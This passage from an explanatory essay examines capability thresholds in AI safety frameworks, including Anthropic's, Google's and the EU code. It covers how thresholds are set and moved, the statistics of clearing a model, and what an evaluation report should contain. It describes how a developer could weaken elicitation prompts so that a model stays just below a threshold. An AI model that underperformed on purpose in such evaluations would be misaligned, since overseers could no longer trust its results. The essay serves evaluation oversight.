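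Thresholds are also harder to reinterpret than general promises. Gekker and colleagues say that a capability threshold should be convenient to measure, correspond strongly to the threat, and be clear enough that experts can agree whether a model has exceeded it. "At most 87 of these 200 tasks" easily meets the first and last conditions, and an auditor with the results could check it in minutes. Establishing whether those tasks correspond to a real attack is much harder.

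Such a rule will have borderline cases, as any rule for switching on a safeguard does. Critics object that it is falsely precise, since nobody thinks that solving an 88th task makes a model dangerous, but borderline cases are harder to see under a rule that relies on expert judgement. Publishing the score and its interval at least lets readers see that a case was close.

A more serious problem is that a threshold can be in the wrong place. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that showed early signs of autonomous replication. A year later, Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had first chosen didn't require those safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. It also argued that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks. The Frontier Model Forum is also cautious about fixing an evaluation plan in advance, because evaluators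 often discover flaws in a test only when they run it.

These are good reasons to allow thresholds to change, but the procedure for changing them matters. Google's framework lets the company move an alert threshold that a model has reached if it judges the model still far from the critical level. That can be sensible, but to an outsider it looks the same as moving a threshold to avoid acting on it. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter. The company would have had to pause training, write new tests and amend the policy with the board's approval before continuing. A developer could also judge the current model by the old threshold and apply the new one from the next model on. The EU's code requires a dated changelog that explains how and why a framework has changed.

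Fixed requirements can also misdirect effort. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy welcomes the removal of some old requirements that seemed to be "distorting our safety efforts". The company now sets public safety goals, but Williams and Freund point out that it describes them as "no hard commitments". That flexibility gives up much of what made thresholds useful.

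The last objection is that developers have an incentive to stay just below the line. The upper-bound rule clears a model with a true rate of 50% in 4% of evaluations. If the developer uses slightly worse prompts that lower that rate by 5 points, the chance of clearance rises to 36%. An outsider who sees only "cleared" can't detect the change. Fixing the elicitation in advance and letting an independent evaluator rerun the test both make this harder to do. Graduated responses also reduce the incentive, because a model just below the line would still face early retesting or limits on further training.

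Most of these objections apply to badly placed thresholds or to verdicts published without the score. They are much weaker when a developer announces a threshold in advance, keeps the scores and changes the threshold openly.

### What to report

Elicitation is probably the hardest item for outsiders to judge. The EU's code requires methods that match what likely attackers could do, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists that requirement alongside the practices of eight developers. Its details include flexible token limits in cyber tests and success rates within five attempts in weapons tests. Without such details, a reader can't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from more tokens or attempts.

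Publishing the tasks themselves could help attackers or let future models train on the answers. A developer can instead number the tasks, publish the results by number and show the full versions to an auditor. For the model that solved 90 tasks, a report might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task-level results | Pass or fail for each of the 200 numbered tasks, with any partial scores |
| Number of runs | One per task |
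| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, fine-tuning and a limit of 50 million tokens per run |
| Score and interval | 45%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 51% |
| Threshold and its date | 50%, set three months before testing |
| Earlier models on the same test | 32 and 60 tasks solved, with the same elicitation |
| Rule applied | Clear the model at 87 tasks or fewer; this model is not cleared, so the safeguards apply |
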